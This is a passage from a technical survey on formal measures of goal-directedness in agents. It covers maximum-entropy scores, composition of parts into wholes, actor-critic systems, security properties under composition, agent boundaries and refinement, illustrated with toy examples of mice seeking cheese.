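$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$, $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this is about 0.07. An agent that does far worse, with $\delta = 0.9$, must still have a model this accurate if it can handle 901 subgoals. The method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, and the agent's first action shows which one is more likely to succeed. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes are an exception, as Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal one need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities, presumably because it only has to know which action is best, not how likely it is to work. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to the two conditions in its title.

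Neither theorem helps to find an unknown goal, since both take the goal as given. Richens and colleagues point out that planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of the world, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model, and their method derives a model from a policy and a goal. If a tester knows only the policy, different combinations of goals and beliefs can explain it. A mouse that goes left when the cheese is usually on the right may be avoiding cheese, or it may want cheese and be wrong about where the cheese is.

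### Tests of language models

Testers of language models usually state the goal in the prompt, so the uncertainty is whether the model pursues it. Everitt and colleagues corrected their scores for ability and found that most models were not fully goal-directed, but this finding applies only to their four main tasks and to models from early 2025. A newer model is a different policy, so the scores may not carry over to it.

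*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* makes a similar correction by testing an agent's basic abilities first, since an agent that keeps failing may lack the skill rather than the goal. It then changes the environment. The agent's behaviour changed little when the transformed task was equally difficult, and the agent also coped when it had to achieve one goal as a means to another. But its behaviour depended on the task's difficulty and on irrelevant cues that looked like goals. A test without such cues would have missed their effect, which resembles the earlier case of the agent that preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

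### Refuting and confirming with finitely many traces

What a limited set of tests can establish depends on the form of the claim. The table lists claims about a CoinRun agent and shows what finitely many traces can establish with certainty about each, when the supply of possible levels is unlimited.

| Claim | Can traces refute it? | Can traces confirm it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It gets the coin within 1,000 steps in every level | yes, one trace | no |
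| Within 1,000 steps, it gets the coin in every level or misses it in every level | yes, two traces | no |
| In some level, it runs past the coin to the end | no | yes, one trace |
| Training would produce a different policy if the coin were elsewhere | no | yes, two training runs, if training is deterministic |
| It eventually gets the coin in every level, with no time limit | no | no |
| On average, it gets the coin in at least 90% of levels | no | no |

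*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which each level ends after 1,000 steps, so a single trace can show that the agent failed. Without a time limit, an agent that had wandered for a million steps might still find the coin. Even with the limit, an agent that has succeeded in a million levels may fail in the next.

Testing a claim about an agent's average success rate requires statistics. If an agent succeeds in 90% of levels, the probability that it fails all 20 randomly drawn levels is $10^{-20}$, so 20 failures would practically refute the claim. If it succeeds in 300 randomly drawn levels, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails in less than about 1% of levels. But this bound applies only to the distribution from which the tester drew the levels. After 100,000 successes in levels with the coin at the right end, the bound would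 be 0.003%, but it would not apply to levels with the coin in the middle.

Richens and Everitt's theorem requires low regret under every mixture of changes, and there are infinitely many mixtures. A tester can become practically certain that regret is high under one mixture, but can't establish by testing alone that it is low under all of them. Richens and colleagues' proof needs only $n$ composite goals, so the number of goals to test is finite. But the tester still has to estimate the agent's probability of success at each goal.

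A finite set of finite traces can't by itself confirm a claim about everything a policy would do. If the longest trace has $N$ steps, another policy could take the same actions for the first $N$ steps and different ones afterwards, and the traces would fit both equally well.

This argument fails if the tester has reason to rule out the second policy. Suppose a policy is deterministic and responds only to its current observation. Once the traces include every possible observation, the tester can calculate what the policy would do in any environment with the same signals. Memory makes this much harder. If there are ten possible observations and the policy responds to the last five, the traces must cover 100,000 sequences. The tester also needs to know that the policy remembers no more than five observations, which requires knowledge of how the system works.

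## Whether goal-directedness carries over from parts to wholes

So far we have treated a system as a single policy, but many systems consist of parts that act separately. Kenton and colleagues describe advanced reinforcement-learning systems that pursue goals as a whole even though their components aren't agents. We can ask whether goal-directed parts make a goal-directed whole, and whether a goal-directed whole must have goal-directed parts.

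To score one part with MEG, we hold the other parts' policies fixed and treat them as its environment. To score the whole, we treat all the parts' decisions as coming from one policy. Two small examples derived from the definition show that the answer to both questions is then no.

### Opposed parts and redundant parts

Suppose parts A and B each choose +1 or −1 without seeing the other's choice, and the utility is the sum of the two numbers. A always chooses +1 and B always chooses −1.

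1. With B fixed, the utility is A's number minus 1. Playing +1 is A's only best move, so A scores $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.
2. With A fixed, the utility is B's number plus 1. Playing −1 is B's only worst move, and MEG gives consistent failure the same score as consistent success, so B also scores 0.69.
3. Together they always get a utility of 0, which is also what two random players expect. The best-predicting maximum-entropy policy is therefore the uniform one, and the pair scores 0.

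The example depends on counting failure as evidence of a goal. With the signed score that MacDermott and colleagues suggest as an alternative, A gets 0.69, B gets −0.69 and the pair gets 0. We could then describe B as pursuing the opposite goal to A, so it is unsurprising that the pair makes no progress towards either.

The same pair can look highly goal-directed, however, if we don't fix the utility function in advance. Suppose the target variable is the sum, and the utility is 1 when the sum is 0 and 0 otherwise. Since neither part sees the other's move, the only policies that always succeed are A playing +1 with B playing −1, and the reverse. Both are deterministic, so both belong to the maximum-entropy set, and one of them predicts the pair's moves perfectly. For the goal of keeping the sum at 0, the pair therefore scores $2\ln 2 \approx 1.39$, the maximum for two binary decisions. Neither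 part needs to have that goal, because a stalemate produces the same moves as a deliberate balance.

In the second example, two parts each play 0 or 1, and the utility is 1 if at least one of them plays 1. The second part sees the first part's move. Both always play 1, though one would be enough.

1. With the second part fixed, the utility is 1 whatever the first part does. The first part can't affect it and scores 0.
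2. With the first part fixed, the same is true of the second part, which also scores 0.
3. For the pair, three of the four possible sequences of moves give a utility of 1. The most random policy that always succeeds makes these three equally likely. (The first part plays 1 with probability 2/3, and the second part then plays either number with equal probability. If the first part plays 0, the second plays 1.) This policy gives the actual moves probability 1/3, while a uniform guess gives them 1/4.

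The pair therefore scores $\ln\tfrac13 - \ln\tfrac14 = \ln\tfrac43 \approx 0.29$, although each part scores 0.

One could object that each part scores 0 only because its partner always succeeds. If the second part played at random, playing 1 would be the first part's only best move, and the first part would score 0.69. If the first part played at random, the second would score about 0.35, because its move would matter only when the first had played 0. Each part's score therefore depends on its environment, as discussed earlier, and here the environment is the other part. Agent discovery is less affected by this dependence, because the experimenter varies the other part's decision rule too. If the first part always plays 0, and the second plays 1 when success is rewarded and 0 when failure is rewarded, the experimenter will find that the second part adapts.

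### When the whole can't exceed the sum

The whole can score more than its parts combined only under certain conditions. Suppose each of $k$ parts makes one decision, which doesn't affect the other parts' decisions or what they see. Suppose also that the utility is a sum $U_1 + \dots + U_k$, where $U_i$ depends only on part $i$'s decision and chance.

1. The entropy and the expected utility of the whole policy are both sums with one term per part. Maximising total entropy at a given total utility therefore gives each part its own soft-optimal policy, with the same $\beta$ for all of them.
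2. Let $G_i(\beta)$ be how much better than chance the soft-optimal policy with parameter $\beta$ predicts part $i$'s actual moves. The score of the whole is the largest value of $\sum_i G_i(\beta)$ for any single $\beta$, including infinite ones.
3. When we score part $i$ alone, the other terms of the utility don't depend on its decision, so they don't change its soft-optimal policies. Its score is the largest value of $G_i(\beta)$.
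4. Choosing one $\beta$ for all parts can't do better than choosing the best $\beta$ for each. Hence

$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\text{whole}} = \max_{\beta} \sum_i G_i(\beta) \;\leq\; \sum_i \max_{\beta} G_i(\beta) = \sum_i \mathrm{MEG}_i.$$

The two sides are equal if one $\beta$ is best for every part. For example, let two mice each look for their own piece of cheese, with utilities of +1 and −1 as before. If each goes to its cheese with probability 0.8, each scores 0.193 and the pair scores 0.386. If one mouse always goes to its cheese and the other does so with probability 0.8, their separate scores add up to 0.89, but the pair scores only 0.74. The shared $\beta$ predicts that each mouse succeeds 90% of the time, which is too low for the first and too high for the second. A whole can therefore score less than the sum of its parts even if the parts have the same kind of goal and differ only in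 skill.

The whole's MEG can't fall to 0 in that case, though. If every part does better than a random player, their total utility is also above the random level, so MEG is positive. When utility is additive, the parts can cancel out completely only if some do better than random and others do worse. In the redundant pair, a second success adds nothing to the first, so the pair's utility isn't a sum and the upper bound doesn't apply to it.

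Even a high score for a part doesn't show that the part aims at the goal of the whole. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if some intermediate variables screen off a decision from a later outcome, the decision scores at least as high for the intermediate variables as for the outcome. This holds when the utility function can be any function of the target variables. Suppose a worker affects whether a car runs only by tightening its bolts. The worker must then score at least as high for the state of the bolts as for whether the car runs, and the two scores don't show whether the worker cares about the car.

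### Committees without a goal

In these examples, we started with a utility function and asked how well it predicted the whole. But sometimes every part has a suitable utility function and the whole does not. The standard example is the majority cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century.

Three mice vote on what to eat. Each has a strict order of preference, shown in the column heading, and votes for whichever of the two foods on offer it prefers.

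| Foods on offer | Mouse 1: cheese, nuts, seeds | Mouse 2: nuts, seeds, cheese | Mouse 3: seeds, cheese, nuts | Majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cheese or nuts | cheese | nuts | cheese | cheese |
| nuts or seeds | nuts | nuts | seeds | nuts |
| seeds or cheese | cheese | seeds | seeds | seeds |

The majority prefers cheese to nuts, nuts to seeds, and seeds to cheese. No utility function can explain all three choices, because it would have to assign cheese a higher number than nuts, nuts a higher number than seeds, and seeds a higher number than cheese.

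If the three pairs are equally likely and the target variable is the food chosen, the committee's MEG is 0 for every utility function over foods. It chooses each food a third of the time, as a random chooser would, so its expected utility is the same as the random chooser's. The committee therefore has no goal concerning food, even though its members are goal-directed. Each mouse would score 0.69 if it chose alone. As a member of the committee, it scores 0.46 for its own preferences, because its vote makes a difference for only two of the three pairs.

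If the mice were offered only two of the pairs, cheese or nuts and nuts or seeds, the committee would choose exactly as mouse 1 does and would score 0.69. An observer would need to see its choice from the third pair to find the cycle. Whether there is a cycle also depends on the voters' preferences. If the options lie along a line, such as levels of a tax, and everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite, pairwise majority votes don't produce cycles. The committee could be said to have the goal of doing what most members want, but a utility function for that goal would have to depend on the pair on offer as well as on the food chosen. If utility functions can depend on both, MEG gives every deterministic policy the maximum score.

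Compositional game theory, which Neil Ghani, Jules Hedges and others developed, approaches the question through equilibria. It builds large games out of *open games*, whose inputs and outputs can connect to other games. An open game specifies which strategies are best responses in each context, which includes what came before and the payoffs that will follow from each output. When two open games are joined, each becomes part of the other's context. A combination of strategies is an equilibrium of the whole if every player responds as well as it can to the others.

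This gives an exact rule for joining the parts, but an equilibrium is not a goal of the whole. Suppose two players get 1 each if both play 1, and nothing otherwise. Both playing 0 is an equilibrium because neither player can do better by changing its move alone, yet the pair gets the worst possible result.

### Agents as pooled distributions

The parts could combine their preferences by averaging instead of voting. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) represent an agent as a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes and treat the more probable outcomes as the ones the agent favours. Agent $i$'s welfare from outcome $o$ is $\log P_i(o)$. They choose the logarithm because neural networks are usually trained to maximise the log probability of their training data.

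To combine agents, they take a weighted average of their welfare functions and convert the result back into a distribution. This is the *logarithmic pool*,

$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{w_i},$$

where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and $Z$ makes the probabilities do so too. An agent benefits from joining if its expected welfare is higher under $P$ than under its own distribution. The change is

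$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_{P}[\log P_i] - \mathbb{E}_{P_i}[\log P_i].$$

With only two outcomes, if two agents have different distributions, one can gain only if the other loses. This is because the pool lies between the two distributions, and an agent gains only if the pool favours its preferred outcome more strongly than the agent does. If both prefer the same outcome, the agent with the stronger preference loses, and if they prefer different outcomes, both lose.

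With three or more outcomes, all members can gain. Suppose two mice with equal weights both like cheese best but disagree about the alternatives.

| | Cheese | Nuts | Seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mouse 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Mouse 2 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.9375 | 0.03125 | 0.03125 |
| Simple average | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each mouse's expected welfare is −0.358 under its own distribution. It rises to −0.318 under the logarithmic pool and falls to −0.445 under the simple average. Lee and colleagues prove that simple averaging, even with unequal weights, can never make one member better off without making another worse off. They compare such averaging to picking one member at random as dictator. A short proof uses their formula $\Delta_i = H(P_i) - H(P) - \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_i)$, where KL measures the difference between distributions. The entropy of an average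 of distributions is at least the average of their entropies, and KL is never negative, so the weighted sum of the $\Delta_i$ can't be positive.

These gains may not show anything about cooperation. Mouse 1's welfare would rise to −0.105 if it got cheese every time, even without a partner. In this framework, an agent usually gains from any change that makes its favourite outcome more certain, because its distribution describes both what it does and what it wants. The mice gain from pooling because their disagreements cancel out and leave a stronger preference for cheese.

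The framework also gives a weak answer to whether a whole needs goal-directed parts. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability is the logarithmic pool of any number of distinct agents. The existence of such parts is therefore trivial, much as it is trivial that some utility function fits any behaviour. Requiring every part to gain strictly from the combination is a real restriction. If a distribution meets it, so do all distributions close enough to it. But for any number of agents, some sets of that size can't form such a group, whatever their weights.

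Benefits to a whole need not reach its parts either. Suppose mouse 1 consists of two subagents with equal weights. One has the distribution (0.908, 0.091, 0.001) over cheese, nuts and seeds, and the other has (0.826, 0.083, 0.092). Pooling them gives mouse 1's distribution, so replacing the mouse with its subagents doesn't change the larger pool. Mouse 1 still gains from pooling with mouse 2, but the first subagent's welfare falls from −0.312 to −0.381 because it strongly dislikes seeds and the pool makes them more likely. Lee and colleagues use a similar construction, which makes one outcome less likely for one subagent, to prove that such cases exist.

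They apply the theory to the *Waluigi effect*, in which training a language model to be helpful can make it easier to elicit the opposite behaviour. Suppose we increase the weight of a benevolent persona, "Luigi", but keep the pooled distribution almost unchanged. If the weights of the personas aligned with Luigi don't fall, the weight of an opposed persona must rise to offset the increase.

That condition matters because reducing the weight of another benevolent persona could offset the increase instead. The result also depends on keeping the model's overall behaviour nearly the same, but training usually aims to change it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the personas are components of a probability model and need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained network.

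### The actor and the critic

Learning systems can also have parts whose goals differ from the goal of the whole. In an *actor-critic* system, the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues model the case of a single action.

The actor chooses an action $A$, which influences the state $S$, which determines the reward $R$. The critic produces a list $Q$ with one estimate for each action. The actor's utility is $Y = Q(A)$, the critic's estimate for the chosen action. The critic's utility is $W = -(R - Y)^2$, which is highest when that estimate equals $R$. So neither the actor nor the critic has the reward itself as its utility.

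Suppose going left brings a reward of 3 and going right brings 5. A well-trained critic estimates 3 and 5, and the actor goes right. If an experimenter swaps the rewards and both components relearn, the critic's estimates become 5 and 3, and the actor switches to the left. But if the experimenter holds the critic's estimates at 3 and 5 after the swap, the actor keeps going right, because its choice depends only on the estimates.

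In the mechanised graph, an arrow therefore runs from the mechanism of the state to the critic's decision rule, but not to the actor's, which responds to that mechanism only through the critic's rule. There are two terminal arrows, one from the mechanism of $Y$ to the actor's rule and one from the mechanism of $W$ to the critic's. These arrows aren't connected, so the algorithm correctly finds two agents, the actor with utility $Y$ and the critic with utility $W$.

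Paul Christiano pointed out in 2019 that drawing the critic as the only agent and treating the actor's choice as a chance variable leads to a false conclusion, even though it seems reasonable. Under the usual analysis of such graphs, an agent has an *instrumental control incentive*, an incentive to control a variable as a means to an end, only for variables on a path from its decision to its utility. In this graph, neither the state nor the reward lies on a path from $Q$ to $W$. The analysis therefore implies that the system isn't trying to influence either of them, although the system as a whole plainly is. The graph is wrong because it leaves out the actor's agency. The critic's estimates influence the state by changing what the actor learns to do.

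The two-agent graph avoids this mistake but doesn't settle the question about the whole, because the incentive analysis applies only to single agents. Kenton and colleagues say that a multi-agent version of the analysis should capture the actor and critic's joint influence.

A coarser graph can represent the whole system as a single agent. It leaves out the critic and both components' utilities, keeping only the action, the state and the reward. The action rule now responds directly to changes in how actions lead to reward, because the arrow between them includes the critic's adaptation. The agent has an incentive to control the state and the reward. Kenton and colleagues regard this graph as an accurate but less detailed description of the same system.

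Both graphs are accurate, so whether the system contains a reward-seeker depends on the level of description. The same is true when a frozen policy and its training process are treated as one system, as discussed earlier. This is a drawback for anyone who wants a single count of agents. MEG wouldn't need the coarser graph here, because if the trained actor always takes the more rewarding of two actions, it scores 0.69 for reward however it learned to do so.

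Merging variables can also join agents that should stay separate. Suppose two players learn to play a game that one wins when a number is high and the other when it is low. If the graph has a separate utility variable for each player, the algorithm finds two agents. If the graph includes only the number, terminal arrows run from the number's mechanism to both decision rules, so the algorithm treats the opponents as one agent with two decisions.

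### Joining systems without leaks

Computer security has a more developed theory of what happens when systems are joined. That theory is relevant here because noninterference, a security property, has the same form as the condition that a decision rule never adapts.

Mantel (2002), in *On the Composition of Secure Systems*, defines a composite system by the events its parts share. A sequence of events is a trace of the whole if, for each part, deleting the events that don't involve that part leaves one of that part's own traces. So if every trace of a part satisfies some trace property, the part keeps that property inside the whole. It also keeps any subset-closed hyperproperty, since joining can only rule out some of its traces. But the property that a mouse's move depends on where the cheese is isn't subset-closed. If a cheese-seeking mouse joins a partner that always puts the cheese on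 the right, only one of the mouse's two traces remains, and its move no longer varies.

Whether the whole keeps secrets is a separate question, because its inputs and outputs differ from those of the parts. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) studies three ways to join two systems. In a *product*, they run side by side without interacting. In a *cascade*, outputs of the first become inputs of the second. With *feedback*, outputs of the second also become inputs of the first. The table shows some of the paper's results for joining two systems that have the same property.

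| Property | Requirement | Kept in a cascade | Kept with feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separability | any possible secret behaviour can occur with any possible public behaviour | yes | yes |
| Noninference | erasing all secret events from a trace gives another possible trace | yes | yes |
| Generalised noninterference | the secret inputs of any trace can occur with the public events of any other | yes | not always |
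| Generalised noninference | erasing the secret inputs from a trace gives another possible trace, if secret outputs may change | yes | not always |

The problem with feedback has been known since McCullough's *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). McCullough conjectured that composing systems without feedback preserves noninterference, and Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved it. They also gave a way to compose systems with feedback that preserves noninterference.

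A small example shows how feedback can create a leak. The bit $x \oplus y$ is 1 if exactly one of the bits $x$ and $y$ is 1, and 0 otherwise.

1. The first part receives a secret bit $h$. It picks a hidden bit $x$, sends it to the second part, and receives a hidden bit $y$ in return. It then publishes $a = h \oplus x \oplus y$.
2. The second part receives $x$, picks $y$, sends it to the first part, and publishes $b = x \oplus y$.
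3. Each part on its own satisfies generalised noninterference. Whatever $h$ and $y$ are, $a$ can be 0 or 1, because $x$ can be either. Whatever $x$ is, $b$ can be 0 or 1, because $y$ can be either.
4. In the joined system, $a \oplus b = h \oplus x \oplus y \oplus x \oplus y = h$. Anyone who sees both public bits can work out the secret.

If the second part sent $y$ elsewhere instead of back to the first part, the first part would publish $h \oplus x$. Both values of $h$ would then be compatible with any pair of public bits, so there would be no leak. Neither part satisfies separability, because the secret and hidden bits together determine what each part publishes.

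Let $h$ be a feature of the environment, such as which side the cheese is on, and let $a$ and $b$ be moves. If the hidden bits come from fair coins, each part's move is equally likely to be 0 or 1 wherever the cheese is. An observer who looked at each part's moves separately would find no sign that the system responds to the cheese, but could always work out the cheese's position from the two moves together. An experimenter who held $x$ and $y$ fixed would find that the first part responds to $h$, so causal experiments can detect a dependence that doesn't show up in the separate distributions.

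A whole can also fail to adapt when its parts do. Suppose two parts both learn to output 1 in one environment and 0 in another, and the whole outputs 1 only if the parts disagree. Because the parts agree in both environments, the whole always outputs 0.

If the decision rule of a whole consists of the decision rules of its parts, and these rules have exactly one solution when they depend on each other, then an adaptive whole must contain at least one adaptive part. If no part's rule responds directly to a change in the environment, the solution stays the same, so the whole doesn't adapt. The adaptive part may have a different goal from the whole, as the critic does. The argument applies to a learning computer only if the contents of its memory count as part of some rule, because the behaviour of its logic gates never changes.

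The security theorems mostly concern the absence of dependence, so they are more useful for showing when a goal can't appear than for predicting when one will. If two parts are each independent of the cheese in the sense of generalised noninterference, and there is no feedback between them, the joined system is independent of it too. The theorems also don't account for how likely each trace is.

Mantel gives another reason not to expect a simple rule. A whole can have a security property that we haven't established for its parts. For example, a whole whose secret and public components have no connection satisfies most restrictions on information flow. Mantel also notes that McLean's theory doesn't cover every property known to survive composition.

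### Where to draw the boundary

All of this assumes that we know which things are parts and what lies outside the whole. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that there is no uniquely correct way to draw these boundaries. They take an agent to be something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a *reference frame*, an arbitrary choice of prior commitments.

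They illustrate the choice of boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. We could count the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. A similar choice changes the MEG of the earlier mouse, even though its movements stay the same. The mouse always follows a smell, which indicates the correct side 80% of the time. If we count its nose as part of the environment, the mouse observes only the smell, and its MEG is 0.69. If we count the nose as part of the mouse, the mouse observes the cheese's position and goes to the correct side with probability 0.8, so its MEG is only 0.19.

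Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, finds the same problem in the theory of reinforcement learning. Programs that learn video games often reduce the resolution of the screen first, and we can treat this step as part of the program or part of the game. The best achievable value generally depends on the choice. In his simplest example, two situations are equally likely, and the only available action earns 1 in the first and 0 in the second. The learner can't tell them apart, so it estimates a reward of 0.5. This estimate is right if the step that merges the situations belongs to the environment, but wrong in both situations if the step belongs to the learner. A standard theorem guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.5 under the first description but only −0.5 under the second, although the learner gets 0.5 either way.

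Jiang responds by looking for results that don't depend on the boundary. He states the theorem's assumptions using only the learner's own estimates, averaged over data that arise naturally. The new theorem guarantees 0.5 under both descriptions. This suggests a reply to Abel and colleagues. Although we have to choose a boundary, not every property depends on the choice. The mouse's expected utility is 0.6 whichever side of the boundary its nose is on. But the best it could have done is 1 if it observes the cheese and 0.6 if it observes only the smell, so measures that compare a policy with what was possible depend on the boundary.

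That reply defends some facts about performance, but it doesn't yet defend any definition of a goal. Abel and colleagues could also point out that the other three conditions raise the same difficulty even after we agree on a boundary. For instance, a policy that maps each observation to an action is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the mapping itself has to change. Still, they give philosophical arguments rather than a proof, and they leave a formal definition of reference frames to future work. They also suggest that we might choose frames by how well they help us predict or explain a system, so the choice need not be arbitrary.

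Another objection is that some systems have boundaries of their own. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019) considers defining an agent as an open physical system that maintains its own causal borders and whose actions originate within it. It suggests finding those borders with the mathematics of integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that measures how strongly the parts of a system constrain one another. Researchers have used this kind of analysis to pick out highly integrated groups of nodes in larger networks. But there are several methods for finding borders, and choosing this one would still require a reason. Even if it placed the nose inside the mouse, an observer who wanted to know how well the mouse uses what it smells would have good reason to draw the boundary behind the nose.

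## Whether goal-directedness survives refinement

Engineers often start with a loose description of a system and replace it with more exact ones until a machine can carry one out. Each replacement is a *refinement*. It can rule out behaviour that the earlier description permitted, or describe the system with finer variables. After either kind of refinement, a system that looked goal-directed may no longer look so, and vice versa.

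### Removing permitted behaviours

Ruling out behaviour leaves a subset of the permitted traces. Every trace property survives this, because if all the permitted traces lie in a set $P$, so do those that remain. For example, if no permitted trace has the mouse in the left square, making the mouse more predictable can't put it there.

This assumes that the refined system's complete traces are among those that satisfy the property. Attie (2018), in *On the Refinement of Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems*, discusses a database that must eventually answer every query. The specification expresses this requirement by marking some of its traces as live. An implementation can produce only traces that the specification allows and still produce some that aren't live, so liveness needs a separate check.

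Hyperproperties can fail to survive refinement in a more basic way. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit $h$. It can output 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the requirement that its possible outputs not depend on $h$. A system that always outputs $h$ is a refinement of it, since it does only what the first system permits, but it reveals the secret. Kammüller (2024), in *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II*, calls this the "refinement paradox". Clarkson and Schneider show that the hyperproperties that always survive refinement are exactly the subset-closed ones. Mantel (2001) instead proposes special refinement operators that preserve information-flow properties.

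Goal-directedness has a similar problem. Suppose a specification allows a mouse to go left or right, wherever the cheese is. The specification gives no probabilities, so it has no MEG. If we treat the mouse as flipping a fair coin, it scores 0. But a mouse that always goes to the cheese also refines the specification, and it scores 0.69. So does a mouse that always goes left, which scores 0 when the cheese is equally often on each side. We therefore can't use the coin-flipping mouse's score to predict the score of the mouse an engineer eventually builds.

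We can avoid this mistake by making claims about all the permitted policies. Claims such as "every permitted policy scores at least 0.5" and "every permitted policy scores at most 0.1" survive refinement, because refinement only removes permitted policies. Neither claim is true of the specification "may go either way", so refining it cannot break either guarantee.

Refinement affects the other two definitions differently. For a fixed environment and trace length, "this trace is more likely to come from an agent than from a device" is a trace property, so it survives refinement if every permitted trace has it. For agent discovery, "the decision rule never adapts" survives because it is subset-closed, but adaptation may not. For example, if a specification requires only that a training process return some rule for choosing a side, an engineer can refine it into a process that always returns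 "go right".

These comparisons assume that the refinement removes only the mouse's choices. If someone also deletes the traces in which the cheese is on the right, an always-left mouse gets the cheese in every remaining trace, even though the mouse hasn't changed.

Requiring a property to hold in every refinement can be too strict. *On Refinement−Closed Security Properties and Nondeterministic Compositions* points out that a system can seem to violate such a property because of two behaviours from incompatible refinements of its components. Suppose a box contains either a mouse that always goes left or one that always goes right, and we don't know which. Our description has to permit all four combinations of cheese position and move. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is formally a refinement of this description, so the description fails the requirement that no refinement respond to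 the cheese, even though neither mouse that could be in the box responds to it.

### Resolving a random choice

Suppose a mouse adopts policy $\pi_1$ with probability $w$ and $\pi_2$ with probability $1-w$, then keeps to it throughout. Let $\bar\pi$ be the single policy that gives the same distribution over traces as this random choice. For a fixed utility function and environment, MacDermott and colleagues' definition implies a general inequality involving the scores of the possible outcomes.

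1. The utility function and environment determine the set of maximum-entropy policies, so the candidate predictors are the same for $\pi_1$, $\pi_2$ and $\bar\pi$.
2. For a predictor $m$, let $f_m$ be the log probability that it gives to the actions in a trace, minus that of a uniform guess. This number depends only on the trace. Its average for $\bar\pi$ is therefore $w\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}[f_m] + (1-w)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_2}[f_m]$.
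3. MEG is the largest such average over all predictors. Using one predictor for both policies can't do better than choosing the best predictor for each, so

$$\mathrm{MEG}(\bar\pi) = \max_m \big( w\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}[f_m] + (1-w)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_2}[f_m] \big) \leq w\,\mathrm{MEG}(\pi_1) + (1-w)\,\mathrm{MEG}(\pi_2).$$

4. A weighted average can't exceed the larger of the two scores. At least one of the policies therefore scores no lower than the mixture.

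The argument works for any number of policies. MEG is a maximum of functions that are linear in the distribution of traces, so it is convex.

The follower, which goes to the cheese with probability 0.8 and scores 0.19, could be a mouse that decides at the start whether to seek the cheese (probability 0.8) or avoid it (probability 0.2). Both outcomes then score 0.69. It could also be a mouse that decides at the start to seek the cheese (probability 0.6), always go left (0.2) or always go right (0.2). This mouse still gets the cheese 80% of the time, but the outcomes score 0.69, 0 and 0. Resolving the choice can thus raise or lower the score. The inequality guarantees only that at least one outcome scores 0.19 or more.

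It also holds when the goal is unknown, because that only adds predictors. But the policies may then get their scores from different goals, as the seeker and the avoider would if we counted only success as evidence of a goal.

### When a choice is settled

Staying within the permitted traces is not enough for a refinement to preserve hyperproperties in general. Attiya and Enea (2019) study this problem in *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* for *concurrent objects*, data structures that several threads of a program use at once. One of their examples is a stack, where a push adds a value and a pop removes the most recent one.

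1. One thread pushes 0 and then pops a value. Another pushes 1 and then pops a value. After both pushes, a third thread pushes 2 and then reads a secret bit.
2. Suppose every push and pop happens in a single step. A pop that comes before the third thread reads the secret can't depend on it. A later pop can return only 2 or whichever of 0 and 1 went onto the stack last, so it can't match both values of the secret. No way of scheduling the threads makes the first thread's pop always equal the secret.
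3. Now suppose a pop takes two steps. It notes how much of the storage is in use, then searches downwards from there for a value. A scheduler lets the first thread push before the second, and pauses both pops after their first step, before the 2 arrives.
4. Once the third thread has read the secret, whichever pop resumes first gets 1 and the other gets 0. The scheduler resumes the first thread first if the secret is 1, and the second thread first if it is 0. The first thread's value now always equals the secret.

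Each individual result is also possible with single-step operations. The leak arises because the result of the two-step pop is not fixed until after the third thread has read the secret.

A parallel case has two mice that may each go either way. One chooses a side before anyone puts the cheese down, and the other chooses after seeing the cheese. Both can produce all four traces, so each refines the other in the ordinary sense. But only the second mouse's choices can be resolved so that it goes to the cheese every time.

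Attiya and Enea's *strong observational refinement* rules out such replacements. They define a deterministic scheduler as a rule that fixes each of the object's choices based on what has happened so far but leaves the program's choices open. An object $O_1$ strongly refines $O_2$ if, for every program and every deterministic scheduler used with $O_1$, some deterministic scheduler used with $O_2$ produces the same set of observable traces. A hyperproperty that holds under every deterministic scheduler for $O_2$ therefore also holds under every deterministic scheduler for $O_1$.

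The mouse that chooses early strongly refines the mouse that waits, but not the reverse. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. The early mouse's MEG for getting the cheese is then 0, however we resolve its choice. The waiting mouse's MEG can be 0.69, although both mice have the same set of possible traces.

Strong refinement also preserves requirements on probabilities, but only for random choices that are part of the program. A deterministic scheduler fixes everything the object does, so to apply this result to a mouse that flips coins, we would have to count its coin flips as part of the program.

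One can also check strong refinement step by step with a *forward simulation*, which matches each step of the refined object, as it happens, with zero or more steps of the specification. The early mouse can't match the waiting mouse, because it would have to guess which way the waiting mouse will later go. Attiya and Enea prove that a forward simulation exists exactly when one object strongly refines the other, and *Hyperproperty-Preserving Register Specifications* (2024) proves a similar theorem for slightly different definitions. It follows that if one replaces a component of a larger object with a strong refinement of that component, the larger object still strongly refines its own specification.

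Derrick, Doherty and colleagues (2021) found that this result is wrong when traces can be infinite. In their counterexample, two threads each try to add to a shared number, and a scheduler alternates their attempts so that each makes the other fail and neither ever finishes. Both would finish if each addition were a single step. A forward simulation still exists, because it can match every failed attempt with no step. In the same way, a mouse that dithers forever could pass this check against a mouse that always moves.

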